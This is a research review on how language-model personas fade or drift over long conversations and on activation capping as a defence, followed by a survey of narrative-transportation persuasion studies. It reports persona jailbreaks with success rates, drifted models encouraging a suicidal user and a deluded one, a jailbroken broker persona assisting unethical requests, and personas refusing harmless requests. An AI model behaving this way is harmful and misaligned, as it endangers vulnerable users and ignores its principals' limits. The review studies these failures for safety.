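A persona in a product usually has to last longer than one reply, since someone may talk to a tutor or a companion character for an hour. The variable in this section is therefore the number of turns in a conversation. Two teams measured its effect at about the same time and got results that seem to conflict. One team found that models given fictional characters to play turned back into the ordinary assistant, while the other found that models given no character drifted away from it.

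### Characters that fade

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, which ranged from 4 to 49 billion weights. Throughout each conversation, a system prompt described the character in a paragraph and told the model never to reveal that it was an AI.

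Each conversation had 102 rounds (a user's message and a reply), which is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in one large collection of real chatbot logs. Half were interviews about the character's childhood, fears and favourite food. In the other half, the user brought tasks and questions that real people had put to chatbots, such as writing a shortbread recipe or planning four days in Lyon. For comparison, each model also had both kinds of conversation without a persona.

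The researchers then cut every conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no rounds to the full 102. They put each piece in front of the questions from five standard test sets, so the model answered each question as if it came next in the conversation. The questions were the same at every cut, so a change in the answers must come from what preceded them. This design also averages out a good deal of noise, which matters because some characters are inconsistent even without a long conversation. *PICon* (2026) reports consistency scores ranging from 0.31 to 0.92 for persona systems that were asked the same basic questions again in a fresh session.

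A judge model rated the replies within the conversations for the character's knowledge, style, and staying in character, and all three ratings fell. The drop was clear by about the seventh round in the task conversations, where the ratings never recovered, but only near the end in the interviews.

The models also began to resemble their own defaults. On questions that measure five broad personality traits, such as extraversion, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. The wording changed in the same way. At first, "magnificent" was typical of Gaston and "as an AI" was typical of the model without a persona. As conversations went on, the characters used fewer of their own typical words and more of the default model's. By the last round, software found 41% fewer differences in wording between the two. If long contexts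 had simply made the models worse at writing, that would not explain why their replies became more like the default model's.

The refusal test included unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python script. With no conversation before the question, the personas made models comply with more of the unsafe requests. As conversations got longer, refusals rose until they matched or exceeded those of the models without a persona. When asked how to kill someone painfully, Gemma 3 27B at first talked about pressure points in Lestat's voice, but after 102 rounds of interview it flatly refused. This result is more reliable than most because the judge agreed with a human rater on 98% of a sample of refusals.

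But the models didn't return to the default in every respect. Personas had also made them refuse more harmless requests. A return to the default would have lowered that refusal rate, which fell after the task conversations but rose after the interviews. When Gemma played the witch Mary Sibley, it was at first willing to discuss how to stage a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused. Some late refusals were also in character. Gemini, playing the teenager Juno, wouldn't give out Minnie Mouse's address because it wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant". A model can therefore refuse as often as it does by default while still in character.

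Larger models lost less of the character, though even Gemini lost some. Every conversation fit well within the model's context window, so the system prompt was never cut off.

### Why a persona would fade

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona's description, which plausibly explains part of the effect. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Kenneth Li and others in which personas faded within a few turns as the models' attention to the system prompt declined. But dilution alone would make a persona fade equally fast in conversations of the same length, and task conversations weakened the persona more than interviews with the same number of tokens did.

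The idea that context accumulates as evidence has the opposite problem. A hundred replies in Gaston's voice are a hundred more examples of Gaston, which should make the persona almost impossible to dislodge under the belief dynamics formula. That didn't happen with the tasks, because a shortbread recipe is much the same whoever gives it. The reply mostly looks like an assistant's, so the next reply has one more assistant-like example to follow.

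The persona also weakened in interviews, which is harder to explain because the replies there were about the character's own life. Perhaps each slightly generic answer makes the next a little more generic. On one test, which asked about the character's own experiences and expertise, the quality of answers fell by similar amounts after interviews and after tasks. So the number of turns, or something that grows with it, seems to have an effect of its own.

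### One direction from 275 roles

Lu and colleagues first asked where the default assistant sits among all the characters a model can play. They followed the same steps with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of another model, from accountants and tutors to ghosts and swarms, and five system prompts for each role.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. It also gave 1,200 replies as itself.
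3. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the model was playing the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers kept the roles with at least ten usable replies.
4. They averaged the activations in a middle layer over these replies to get one point per role, much as Bhattacharyya's team did for personas. A role that the model sometimes played only partly could have two points.
5. They looked for the direction in which the points were most spread out, using a standard method called principal component analysis.

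In all three models, this direction had evaluators, reviewers and other professionals at one end and characters such as bards, tricksters and ghosts at the other. The roles fell in a very similar order in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was almost at the professional end, within 3% of the full range, but was somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions. So the biggest difference between characters inside these models is roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

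For their later experiments, the researchers used a simpler definition that gives much the same direction. They subtracted the average activations for the fully played roles from the average for the default replies to get the Assistant Axis. They then projected each new reply's average activations onto this axis, which gives a single number. A higher number means that the reply is closer to the assistant. The projection discards all other information in the activations.

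The researchers pushed the models along the axis by adding to their activations. Qwen normally keeps its own name when told to be a debugger, but when pushed away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing models towards the assistant made them less vulnerable to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without a push, those jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model.

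Much of this structure seems to come from pre-training. When the researchers put the same role-played replies through the base version of Gemma, the main directions were nearly the same. Base models pushed towards the assistant were more likely to describe themselves as doing supportive work such as therapy or consulting.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 would mean an identical direction, so its direction hardly depends on the choice of roles.

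It is less certain what the axis measures. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction of the assistant. The paper also reports a group of internal features that were nearly inactive when the model spoke as the assistant, more active in role-play and much more active in stories. A reply far from the assistant end may therefore mean that the model has started writing something like fiction, which need not involve a lasting change of character.

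### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from its default assistant persona during a conversation in which nobody has told it to change. Lu and colleagues looked for drift by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about personal problems, and philosophical discussions of AI. The tested models had no system prompt.

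The models drifted only slightly from the assistant persona in coding conversations. Writing conversations were mostly similar, though Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because the simulated users asked for particular creative voices. All three models drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The pattern held whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

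The researchers also grouped the users' messages by meaning and compared where the model's next replies to each group fell on the axis. These examples paraphrase theirs.

| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Give me a checklist for spotting extra rows in the data | You're still hedging and performing your constraints |
| Would removing the negative eigenvalues bias the result? | Tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out |
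| This option is closest, but it has too many buzzwords | Make it rougher and more ironic |
| How do you usually set the thresholds for test coverage? | My hands shook badly at a pottery class last month |

Leaving the default made harmful answers more likely but not inevitable. In a separate test, Qwen answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful one. The further its first reply was from the assistant, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first reply was close to the assistant, the second was very rarely harmful. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

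Some individual conversations are worrying because the user never asked for a persona. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. Llama was cautious at first but later claimed a special relationship with the user. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and failed to recognise an emergency. In another, a user's family was worried about them, but Qwen assured the user that they were "touching the edges of something real".

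### The number of turns or what they contain

Both teams used models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain why one team saw a return to the default and the other a departure from it. The conversations differ more in their starting points and subjects. Gaston starts far from the assistant and then spends a hundred rounds on recipes and travel plans, while Llama starts as the assistant and the conversation turns to somebody's despair. In both experiments, ordinary tasks coincide with assistant-like behaviour, so the results may come from a single tendency to become the kind of speaker the conversation calls for.

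One conversation from Lu and colleagues shows both drift and return. A jailbreak prompt told Qwen to be an information broker who deals in insider tips, which moved it far from its default assistant persona. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, and came back when the user asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen had gone along with every unethical request up to this point, but after enough of these practical explanations it was within the assistant's normal range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

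The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. In a conversation about grief, nearly every message is about grief, so the latest one is also a good summary of the earlier ones. If the topic stays the same, the model's position will also hardly change from turn to turn, which leaves little change for any message to predict. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history, researchers need to put the same message after different histories. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did that, with different measures, and found that the history affected the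 answer.

A better test of whether the number of turns matters came about by accident. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul, which ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. Between conversations, a scheduled program sent Paul automated messages, called heartbeats, to make it check for new tasks. One day Paul answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro first guessed that the repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away.

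That guess was wrong. When the system prompt contained the persona on every turn, he saw no failures in 46 tests, one of which replayed the original conversation word for word. The surrounding software had caused the problem by sending Paul's description only when a session began. On later turns, the model received the whole conversation it had held as Paul without the instruction to be him.

Fraile Navarro then deliberately removed the description and varied the number of heartbeats. At least one sign of failure appeared in 10 of 10 sessions after one heartbeat, 10 of 10 after three, 7 of 10 after seven and 10 of 10 after fifteen. When a conversation rich in Paul's personality replaced the heartbeats, no visible failures appeared in 20 sessions, even though the description was still missing. Restoring the description brought Paul back every time. In this experiment, failure depended strongly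 on the kind of turn but not on the number of turns.

The zero failures may overstate how well the Paul persona lasted, though. In a later test, ten agents without the description chatted normally with the user but said they were Claude when asked directly. Of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered after the user contradicted them, only one still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. Fraile Navarro began asking about identity only after the experiment with the rich conversation, so some of those 20 agents might also have said they were Claude if asked. The software also had its own system prompt for a Claude-based agent, which may have made Claude the natural identity to return to.

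These results need not contradict the fading of Gaston, whose description never disappeared. Fraile Navarro looked for outright failures of identity over at most 15 heartbeats, and Gaston's style and personality could have faded long before the model stopped identifying itself as Gaston.

### Coding sessions that also cause drift

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding reliably keeps models in their default state. They used 57 real sessions that people had donated from their work with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied a session as it stood at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question never entered the original session.

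The researchers measured the assistant's default cautious, impersonal manner, which a judge model scored from 0 to 3. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it doesn't have preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. Drift here means a lower score after real work than after filler.

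Researchers gave 23 models the same 1,242-turn session, and 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost almost nothing. When they added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already there at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly as the session went on. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real one. So the drift depended mostly on the kind of text rather than its amount, which supports the general idea that content matters more than the number of turns. But the drift itself conflicts with the more specific claim that coding keeps a model close to its default.

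The difference in measures may explain the conflict. Lu's team recorded a model's activations while it answered coding questions. Ding's team asked about personal preferences after the coding, and found that direct questions about identity still got normal answers. A model could remain an assistant in every important sense and still become more willing to name a favourite language. Both teams tested Qwen 3 32B, which stayed near the assistant in Lu's coding conversations but shifted in manner in all 57 of the real sessions. Ding's team also steered a model along one internal direction, but its manner didn't return to normal. A model's identity as an assistant and its usual manner look like two different defaults, and the Assistant Axis may capture only one of them.

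The size of the shift is also in doubt. Ding and colleagues compared five judge models on the larger set of sessions, and some judges' scores showed drift while others showed the opposite. The combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The researchers therefore give more weight to measures that need no judge, such as counts of phrases like "as an AI", and to the ranking of the models, which was more stable.

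Their remedy, an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted just before the question, restored the cautious manner in nearly all the models. But the exchange includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which more or less supplies the answer to a question about its favourite language. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that a little recent text outweighs hours of work.

Conversation length does seem to matter when two models talk to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When both speakers were copies of the same model, the debates began with similar text but then diverged, and each model settled into its own way of arguing, whatever the topic. This also happened when the speakers had neutral roles instead of sides to defend. When different models debated, they became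 more alike, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Here the topic had less influence than the identity of the speakers, which counts against a theory based on subject matter. But each model also supplied the other's context, so the content changed along with the number of turns. Ko and Geiping measured the text of the replies, not the models' activations, so they can't show whether the models moved away from the assistant in Lu's sense. Their result raises the possibility that simulated users cause some of the drift in other experiments, but that can't be the main explanation for the therapy-like conversations, where three very different simulated users led to the same pattern.

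The obvious next experiment would vary both the starting persona and the content of the conversation. Some models would start as Gaston and others as the assistant. Models in both groups would go through either a hundred rounds of recipes or a hundred rounds of emotional confession, answering the same test questions at each cutoff point. If content determines how the persona changes, recipes should bring the Gaston models back to the assistant persona, while confessions should move both groups away from it, perhaps towards the same devoted companion. If models simply return to their default as text accumulates, the Gaston models should move back towards the assistant persona in both kinds of conversation, and the assistant models should keep it.

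### Activation capping

Developers can't control what users talk about, so Lu and colleagues tried to keep the model in place directly. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and raises any activation that falls below it. With h for the activations at one layer, v for the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ for the minimum, the rule is:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

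The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis. Suppose the minimum is 10. If the position is 12, the difference is 2, the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the difference is −3, so the rule adds 3 along the axis, which raises the position to 10. Ordinary steering with a strength of 3 would move the first activation to 15 and the second to 10, so it would also change a reply that needed no correction.

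Despite its name, this cap is a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one, and applies both to the reasoning of models that might cheat on their tasks. Choosing the limit required a compromise there too, because stronger effects also changed the rest of the reasoning more.

Capping a single layer did little, so the researchers capped 8 neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen and 16 out of 80 in Llama. The minimum that worked best was close to the default assistant's average position. They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a harmful persona, and on four ability tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% with no overall loss on the ability tests, and a few scores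 rose slightly.

That is a good result for such a simple intervention, but a jailbreak that normally works 65% to 88% of the time would still succeed in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts after a 60% reduction. The researchers also chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these same tests, so capping might work somewhat less well on new jailbreaks. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping switched on, Llama's replies acknowledged the user's distress and suggested contact with other people, and Qwen's no longer encouraged the user's delusions.

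With capping, Qwen still played the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. Changing activations thus produced the same division between identity and values seen with the pirate captain and Voldemort. None of the four ability tests involved role-play, so it isn't clear how well a capped model would play a harmless character, which matters to a company selling a Gaston meant to stay in character for a hundred rounds.

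The method also depends on language. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis in 31 languages and found that its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with less text on the web generally had less similar axes. In English, the default assistant was just above the minimum that Lu's team had chosen, but in the other 30 languages it was below, so capping would alter the model's ordinary replies in those languages even when nothing had gone wrong. The changes would be greatest in the languages with the least text.

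They calculated this from the positions and did not run capping. They also tested ordinary steering in nine languages, using a jailbreak that assigns the model a harmful character. On average, the model gave useful help with harmful requests 51% of the time without steering, 23% with a strong push towards the assistant, and 58% with a push in the other direction. So the axis also affects behaviour in languages other than English. An axis extracted from a particular language generally worked slightly better in that language than the English axis did.

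A developer who wanted to use capping worldwide would therefore need to calibrate it for each language and run it on every token the model reads or writes. Training a model to stay close to the assistant persona would avoid that work, if developers can do it without making the model worse at playing the characters people ask for.

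## What absorption in a story does to human readers

Like a novel, a detailed persona presents a person with a past, a voice and a way of seeing things. Psychologists have asked whether readers who become absorbed in a character's world also become less resistant to the ideas in it. If they do, a richer story might weaken a reader's convictions much as a richer persona is supposed to weaken a model's defaults. In this research, the counterpart of a model's default is what people believe without the story, or their habit of objecting to claims they doubt. A "richer" story usually means a more absorbing one, and researchers measure absorption with a questionnaire rather than by counting words.

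### Why an absorbed reader might not object

Transportation is a state in which a reader's attention, mental imagery and feelings all focus on the events of a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and comes back slightly changed. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room and, more importantly, may not think of facts that contradict the story.

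Green and Brock measure transportation by asking readers to rate 15 statements from 1 to 7 after they finish reading, for a total between 15 and 105. Some statements are about attention, such as whether the reader's mind wandered. Others are about emotion or about how vividly the reader pictured a particular character.

Counterarguing means silently raising objections to a message while taking it in. Transportation, or absorption in a story, might reduce it for several reasons. Objecting takes mental effort, and the reader's attention is already on the story. Someone enjoying a story is also reluctant to stop and dispute a detail. And stories usually imply their claims without arguing for them. An essay about the dangers of shopping malls makes claims the reader can dispute, while a story about a murder at a mall may leave only an impression that malls are dangerous.

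Two later theories give characters a larger role. Slater and Rouner's extended elaboration likelihood model builds on an older theory about when people think carefully about arguments. Under this model, according to *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018), absorption in the story and identification with a character both hinder critical thought. Identification also makes the story more enjoyable, which lowers the motivation to criticise.

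Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model focuses more on reactance, the urge to push back when one feels pressed to change. Oschatz and Marker (2020) explain in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* that, under this model, people deep in a story don't notice that anyone is trying to persuade them, and people who feel close to a character trust that character enough to accept an unwelcome message.

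More recent research suggests that absorbed readers are less cut off from the real world than earlier accounts implied. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) describe absorption, or transportation, as a state that rises and falls, with attention sharpest at moments of suspense. In one study they cite, the more transported people also thought more about themselves and the real world. This is some evidence against the idea that absorbed readers have no attention left for objections. They may have plenty of thoughts of their own, but mostly ones that fit the story. Green and Appel think that personal experience strengthens transportation when it agrees with the story, but can make a reader critical when it doesn't.

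### Four experiments with two stories

Green and Brock ran four experiments, with 97, 69, 274 and 258 students. The first three used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story adapted from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death at a mall, where she has gone with her college-age sister, Joan. The students then answered questions about things the story implies but never states, such as how common stabbings are, whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised and whether the world is just.

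In the first experiment, the more transported half of the students gave higher estimates of violence (11.35 compared with 10.26, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations) and liked Katie better. Their beliefs about patients and justice differed in the same direction, but less reliably. In the combined data from the first three experiments, the more transported students held beliefs closer to the story's on every measure.

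These comparisons can't show that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already think malls are dangerous may find a murder in a mall more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the students became, but absorption did predict how much their beliefs about patients and justice changed. This is some evidence against the alternative explanation, though 50 students is a small sample for ruling it out.

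The fourth experiment gives better evidence because the researchers changed how absorbed people were. Students read "Two Were Left", a three-page story in which a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe and neither can bring himself to kill the other. Some students paid attention to what was happening, while others looked for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. Those looking for hard words scored 58.97 for transportation (absorption in the story), and the others scored 63.81.

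The researchers then measured beliefs about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale. Students who had read an unrelated story or none at all scored 4.50, those who had hunted for words in the story scored 4.65, and those who had read it normally scored 4.86. So the distraction, which lowered transportation by about five points, removed more than half of the story's effect.

The distraction may have worked in other ways, though. The word hunters remembered slightly less of the plot, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on the recall test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). It remained significant when they adjusted for a different measure of comprehension.

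### Did absorbed readers object less?

Researchers often detect counterarguing by asking people to list the thoughts they had during a message and counting the unfavourable ones. Green and Brock tried this in the first two experiments but gave up because nobody could classify the thoughts as agreeing or disagreeing with a claim about malls or patients. Students wrote things like "Horrifying", or predicted that the sister would carry emotional scars for life.

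Green and Brock take the absence of rebuttals as a sign that reading a story differs from weighing an argument. But it is also a problem for the theory, because if even the less absorbed readers hardly objected to anything, a lack of objections can't easily explain why the more absorbed readers' beliefs ended up closer to the story.

The researchers therefore invented another measure for the second experiment. At the end of the session, students went back through the story and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more transported half circled an average of 4.13, and the less transported half circled an average of 10.52.

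That is a large difference, but false notes are only an indirect measure of counterarguing. A reader can find every detail of the murder convincing and still think malls are safe, or spot a mistake about hospital rules and still be frightened. Causation could also run the other way, since it is hard to become absorbed in a story whose details keep seeming wrong.

Green and Brock's experiments did not show that lowering absorption makes readers more critical. In the second experiment, they measured false notes, but their reading instructions did not reliably change absorption. In the fourth, they did change absorption but reported no results for false notes.

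### Fact or fiction

Readers do not seem to be more guarded against a story when they know it is made up. Green and Brock told some students that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a physician's dream. The label generally made no difference to transportation, beliefs or feelings about the characters.

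Many students couldn't say afterwards which label they had seen, so they may not have taken it in. Among those who remembered correctly, the groups differed on a few measures, but not in a consistent direction. In the first experiment, students who saw the fiction label gave higher estimates of violence. In the second, those who saw the newspaper label gave answers closer to the story on two other measures.

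Green and Brock fixed this problem in the fourth experiment by making students confirm the label before reading. Only 11 of 165 then got it wrong, and the label still had no effect on beliefs. This is fairly good evidence that people don't set aside what a story implies just because they know it is fiction. However, "Two Were Left" is about whether friends should be loyal, and a made-up story can illustrate that as well as a true one. A label might matter more for a story whose lesson depends on whether the events happened.

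### The size of the effect

Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined later studies of resistance, a broader category that includes counterarguing. Across 15 results from nine experiments, average resistance was 0.213 standard deviations lower for stories than for other kinds of message (d = −0.213). If resistance follows a bell curve, about 58% of the people who got the other message resisted more than the average person who got the story, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

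Ratcliff and Sun also looked at 63 results from 25 studies that measured people's engagement with a story. More engaged people tended to resist less, but the correlation was only r = −0.131. Engagement and resistance therefore shared 1.7% of their variation (the square of the correlation), so engagement is a poor predictor of resistance.

Their test of story length is the closest this research comes to testing whether more of a story has more effect. They found that the strength of the link between engagement and resistance varied with a story's length, genre, medium and characters. A feature film differs from a one-page testimonial in most of these respects, so comparing different studies is a poor way to isolate the effect of length. The test also measured only how closely engagement and resistance are related, so it doesn't show how a reader's resistance would change if an author added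 ten pages to the same story.

Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* that longer messages influenced behaviour more than shorter ones. But their analysis covered statistical messages as well as stories, so the effect of length may have nothing to do with absorption.

Green and Brock's own figures suggest that length isn't what absorbs people. They collected transportation scores for six stories.

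| Story | Pages | Average transportation |
|---|---|---|
| "Two Were Left" | 3 | 61.3 |
| "The Fisherman" | 8 | 60.8 |
| "Murder at the Mall" | 9 | 69.6 to 74.9 |
| "The Sniper" | 10 | 73.5 |
| "The Kidnapping" | 20 | 60.2 |
| "The Raven" | 20 | 59.0 |

The two longest stories were the least absorbing. Different students read each story, and the stories differ in quality (the table compares a researcher's test material with a classic), so the table doesn't rule out some benefit from length. A better comparison is between the original "Murder at the Mall" and a version in which nobody dies and a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. The two versions have the same length and share much of their imagery, but average transportation was 73.9 for the original and 62.3 for the altered version.

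### One story, three audiences

Averages from many studies can hide that a story sometimes has the opposite effect. In *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) gave the same two messages about childcare policy to three groups of Americans. One was a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find good, affordable care. The other argued for the same policies in 521 words, without characters or a plot. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they had counterargued.

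| Group | Counterarguing with the story | Counterarguing without it | Transportation with the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,747 adults, roughly matched to the census | 3.05 | 2.83 | Lower |
| 297 state legislators | 3.45 | 2.93 | No different |
| 500 volunteers from an online research site | 2.63 | 2.73 (not a reliable difference) | Higher |

Only the online volunteers showed the greater absorption in the story that the theory predicts, and even they didn't reliably counterargue less. Xu and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research relied on students and online volunteers, so the published record may make the theory look more dependable than it is. Their volunteers also leaned heavily towards the Democrats (76%, compared with 53% of the adults in the larger sample) and took part in May 2020, when the pandemic had closed many schools and childcare centres. Either difference could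 have changed how they responded to a story about childcare.

In the large sample, the story produced more counterarguing overall but still raised support among people who had initially opposed the policies. Among the legislators, it reduced willingness to promote the policies, apparently because it put off Republicans who had opposed them from the beginning.

Counterarguing's correlation with support for the policies ranged from −0.66 to −0.88, far stronger than any correlation for transportation. The −0.88 correlation, for the legislators, is suspiciously strong. Someone who dislikes a policy will probably also report having argued with a message in its favour, so the two scales may partly measure the same opinion, and the correlations may not show that counterarguing is what matters.

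### Viewers whom a story did not persuade

Conspiracy fiction ought to be a good test of the theory, because it is popular and absorbing and contains many claims that people would normally doubt. Nera and colleagues showed Belgian adults a 44-minute episode of *The X-Files* with evil elites, hidden contact with aliens and murdered witnesses. In their first study, 37 people answered questions about conspiracies after watching and 41 answered them before. Those who answered afterward were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies than those who answered before.

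The first study was too small to be convincing alone, since it had only a 60% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The researchers repeated it with 166 people and again found no effect. They concluded that the evidence from both studies together strongly favours no increase in conspiracy beliefs.

People who were already inclined to believe in conspiracies did enjoy the episode more. In the second study, this was because they found it more plausible and consistent. At least for this episode, then, people's existing beliefs shaped how they received the story, and the story didn't change those beliefs. Green and Brock tried to rule out this reverse explanation for the mall story. A correlation between absorption and belief can't show which one influenced the other.

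Nera and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an episode of *Law and Order* raised support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage didn't raise support for gay marriage. The experimenters thought people were harder to persuade about gay marriage because it was such a prominent issue at the time. If so, a story may change a loosely held belief but not one that a person has had to defend.

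### Whether absorbed readers still weigh arguments

If absorbed readers lack the attention to criticise, as the theory holds, a weak reason inside a story should persuade them about as well as a strong one. But it is also plausible that strong reasons persuade them more, because absorbed readers pay close attention and may take in the reasons better.

In *Argument Strength and the Persuasiveness of Stories*, Schreiner, Appel and colleagues tested this with four claims that few participants accepted, such as that smoothies are unhealthy or that tuition fees are good for students. Each claim appeared in a story with either three strong reasons or three weak ones. Pilot participants had rated the strong reasons at 5.23 out of 7 and the weak ones at 2.20. In some stories, the researchers also scrambled the order of events, which kept the content but disrupted the structure. They measured attitudes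 a week before and immediately after reading.

Strong reasons persuaded more than weak ones, especially among people who had doubted the claim. The difference was greatest for readers deeply absorbed in a story with its normal structure. If absorption stopped people from judging what they read, these readers should have been the least able to tell strong reasons from weak ones.

Rebecca Krause and her colleagues at Northwestern University reached nearly the opposite conclusion, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Study examines the usefulness of stories when trying to persuade others*. They found that putting facts in a story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less persuasive. Krause's explanation is that stories persuade partly by disrupting people's ability to evaluate facts.

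The two results may be compatible, because the comparisons differ. Krause's team compared facts in a story with facts on their own. Schreiner's team put all its reasons in stories and compared readers by how absorbed they were. A story could make the difference between strong and weak facts harder to notice than a plain list does, even if its most absorbed readers still notice more of that difference than the others do. Stories did not make the quality of the argument irrelevant in either experiment.

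### Stories compared with other messages

Whether stories work better than telling people the same thing directly depends a great deal on the comparison. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons of radio dramas, television and film, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, the stories shifted attitudes by about 0.28 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.32 and behaviour by 0.21.

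Fourteen of the comparisons tested a story against a message with the same content but no story. The stories did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any outcome. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of stories may be that people choose to watch them. That benefit wouldn't show up in an experiment where everyone has to watch.

In *The persuasive effects of narratives*, Ma and Nan (2025) examined 30 systematic reviews. They found an overall advantage for stories, but the evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics. So it's fairly safe to say that stories persuade, but much less certain that they persuade better than well-chosen statistics.

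Whatever advantage stories have seems to last. Oschatz and Marker found 14 studies that compared stories with other messages both immediately and after a delay of one to 180 days, about two months on average. The advantage was d = 0.14 at first and 0.16 later, not a reliable difference. It showed in attitudes and intentions, and later in behaviour, but not in beliefs. This is consistent with Green and Brock, whose control group had read nothing on the subject. A story can change beliefs compared with no message, even if a factual leaflet changes them about as much.

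Oschatz and Marker also estimated how much of the advantage comes from transportation. In their model, getting a story raised transportation by 0.21, and each unit of transportation raised persuasion by 0.05. Multiplying the two gives about 0.01, less than a tenth of the total advantage. They found no reliable contribution in the delayed measurements. Only seven of the studies measured people's involvement in the story, so the estimate is rough. If it's roughly right, most of the advantage comes from something other than the absorption the theory describes.

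### Taking on a character's identity

A reader can be absorbed in a novel without becoming any of its characters, so absorption differs from playing a persona. Experience-taking, a term Kaufman and Libby used in 2012 for temporarily assuming a character's identity, is a closer parallel. Green and Appel treat it as another name for identification, in which people temporarily lose awareness of themselves and take on a character's perspective and goals. Identification often accompanies transportation, or absorption in a story, but researchers can measure the two separately.

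Identifying with a character does sometimes seem to make a story's message more persuasive. Nera and colleagues modelled their *X-Files* study on an experiment with *Camino*, a film critical of religion and of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei. People who had just watched the film were more negative about both than people who answered before watching, and the effect depended on how strongly they identified with the main character. The film also removed the usual link between people's politics and their attitudes to religion. This is about the closest this research comes to showing a character override a default, although the researchers measured attitudes straight after the film.

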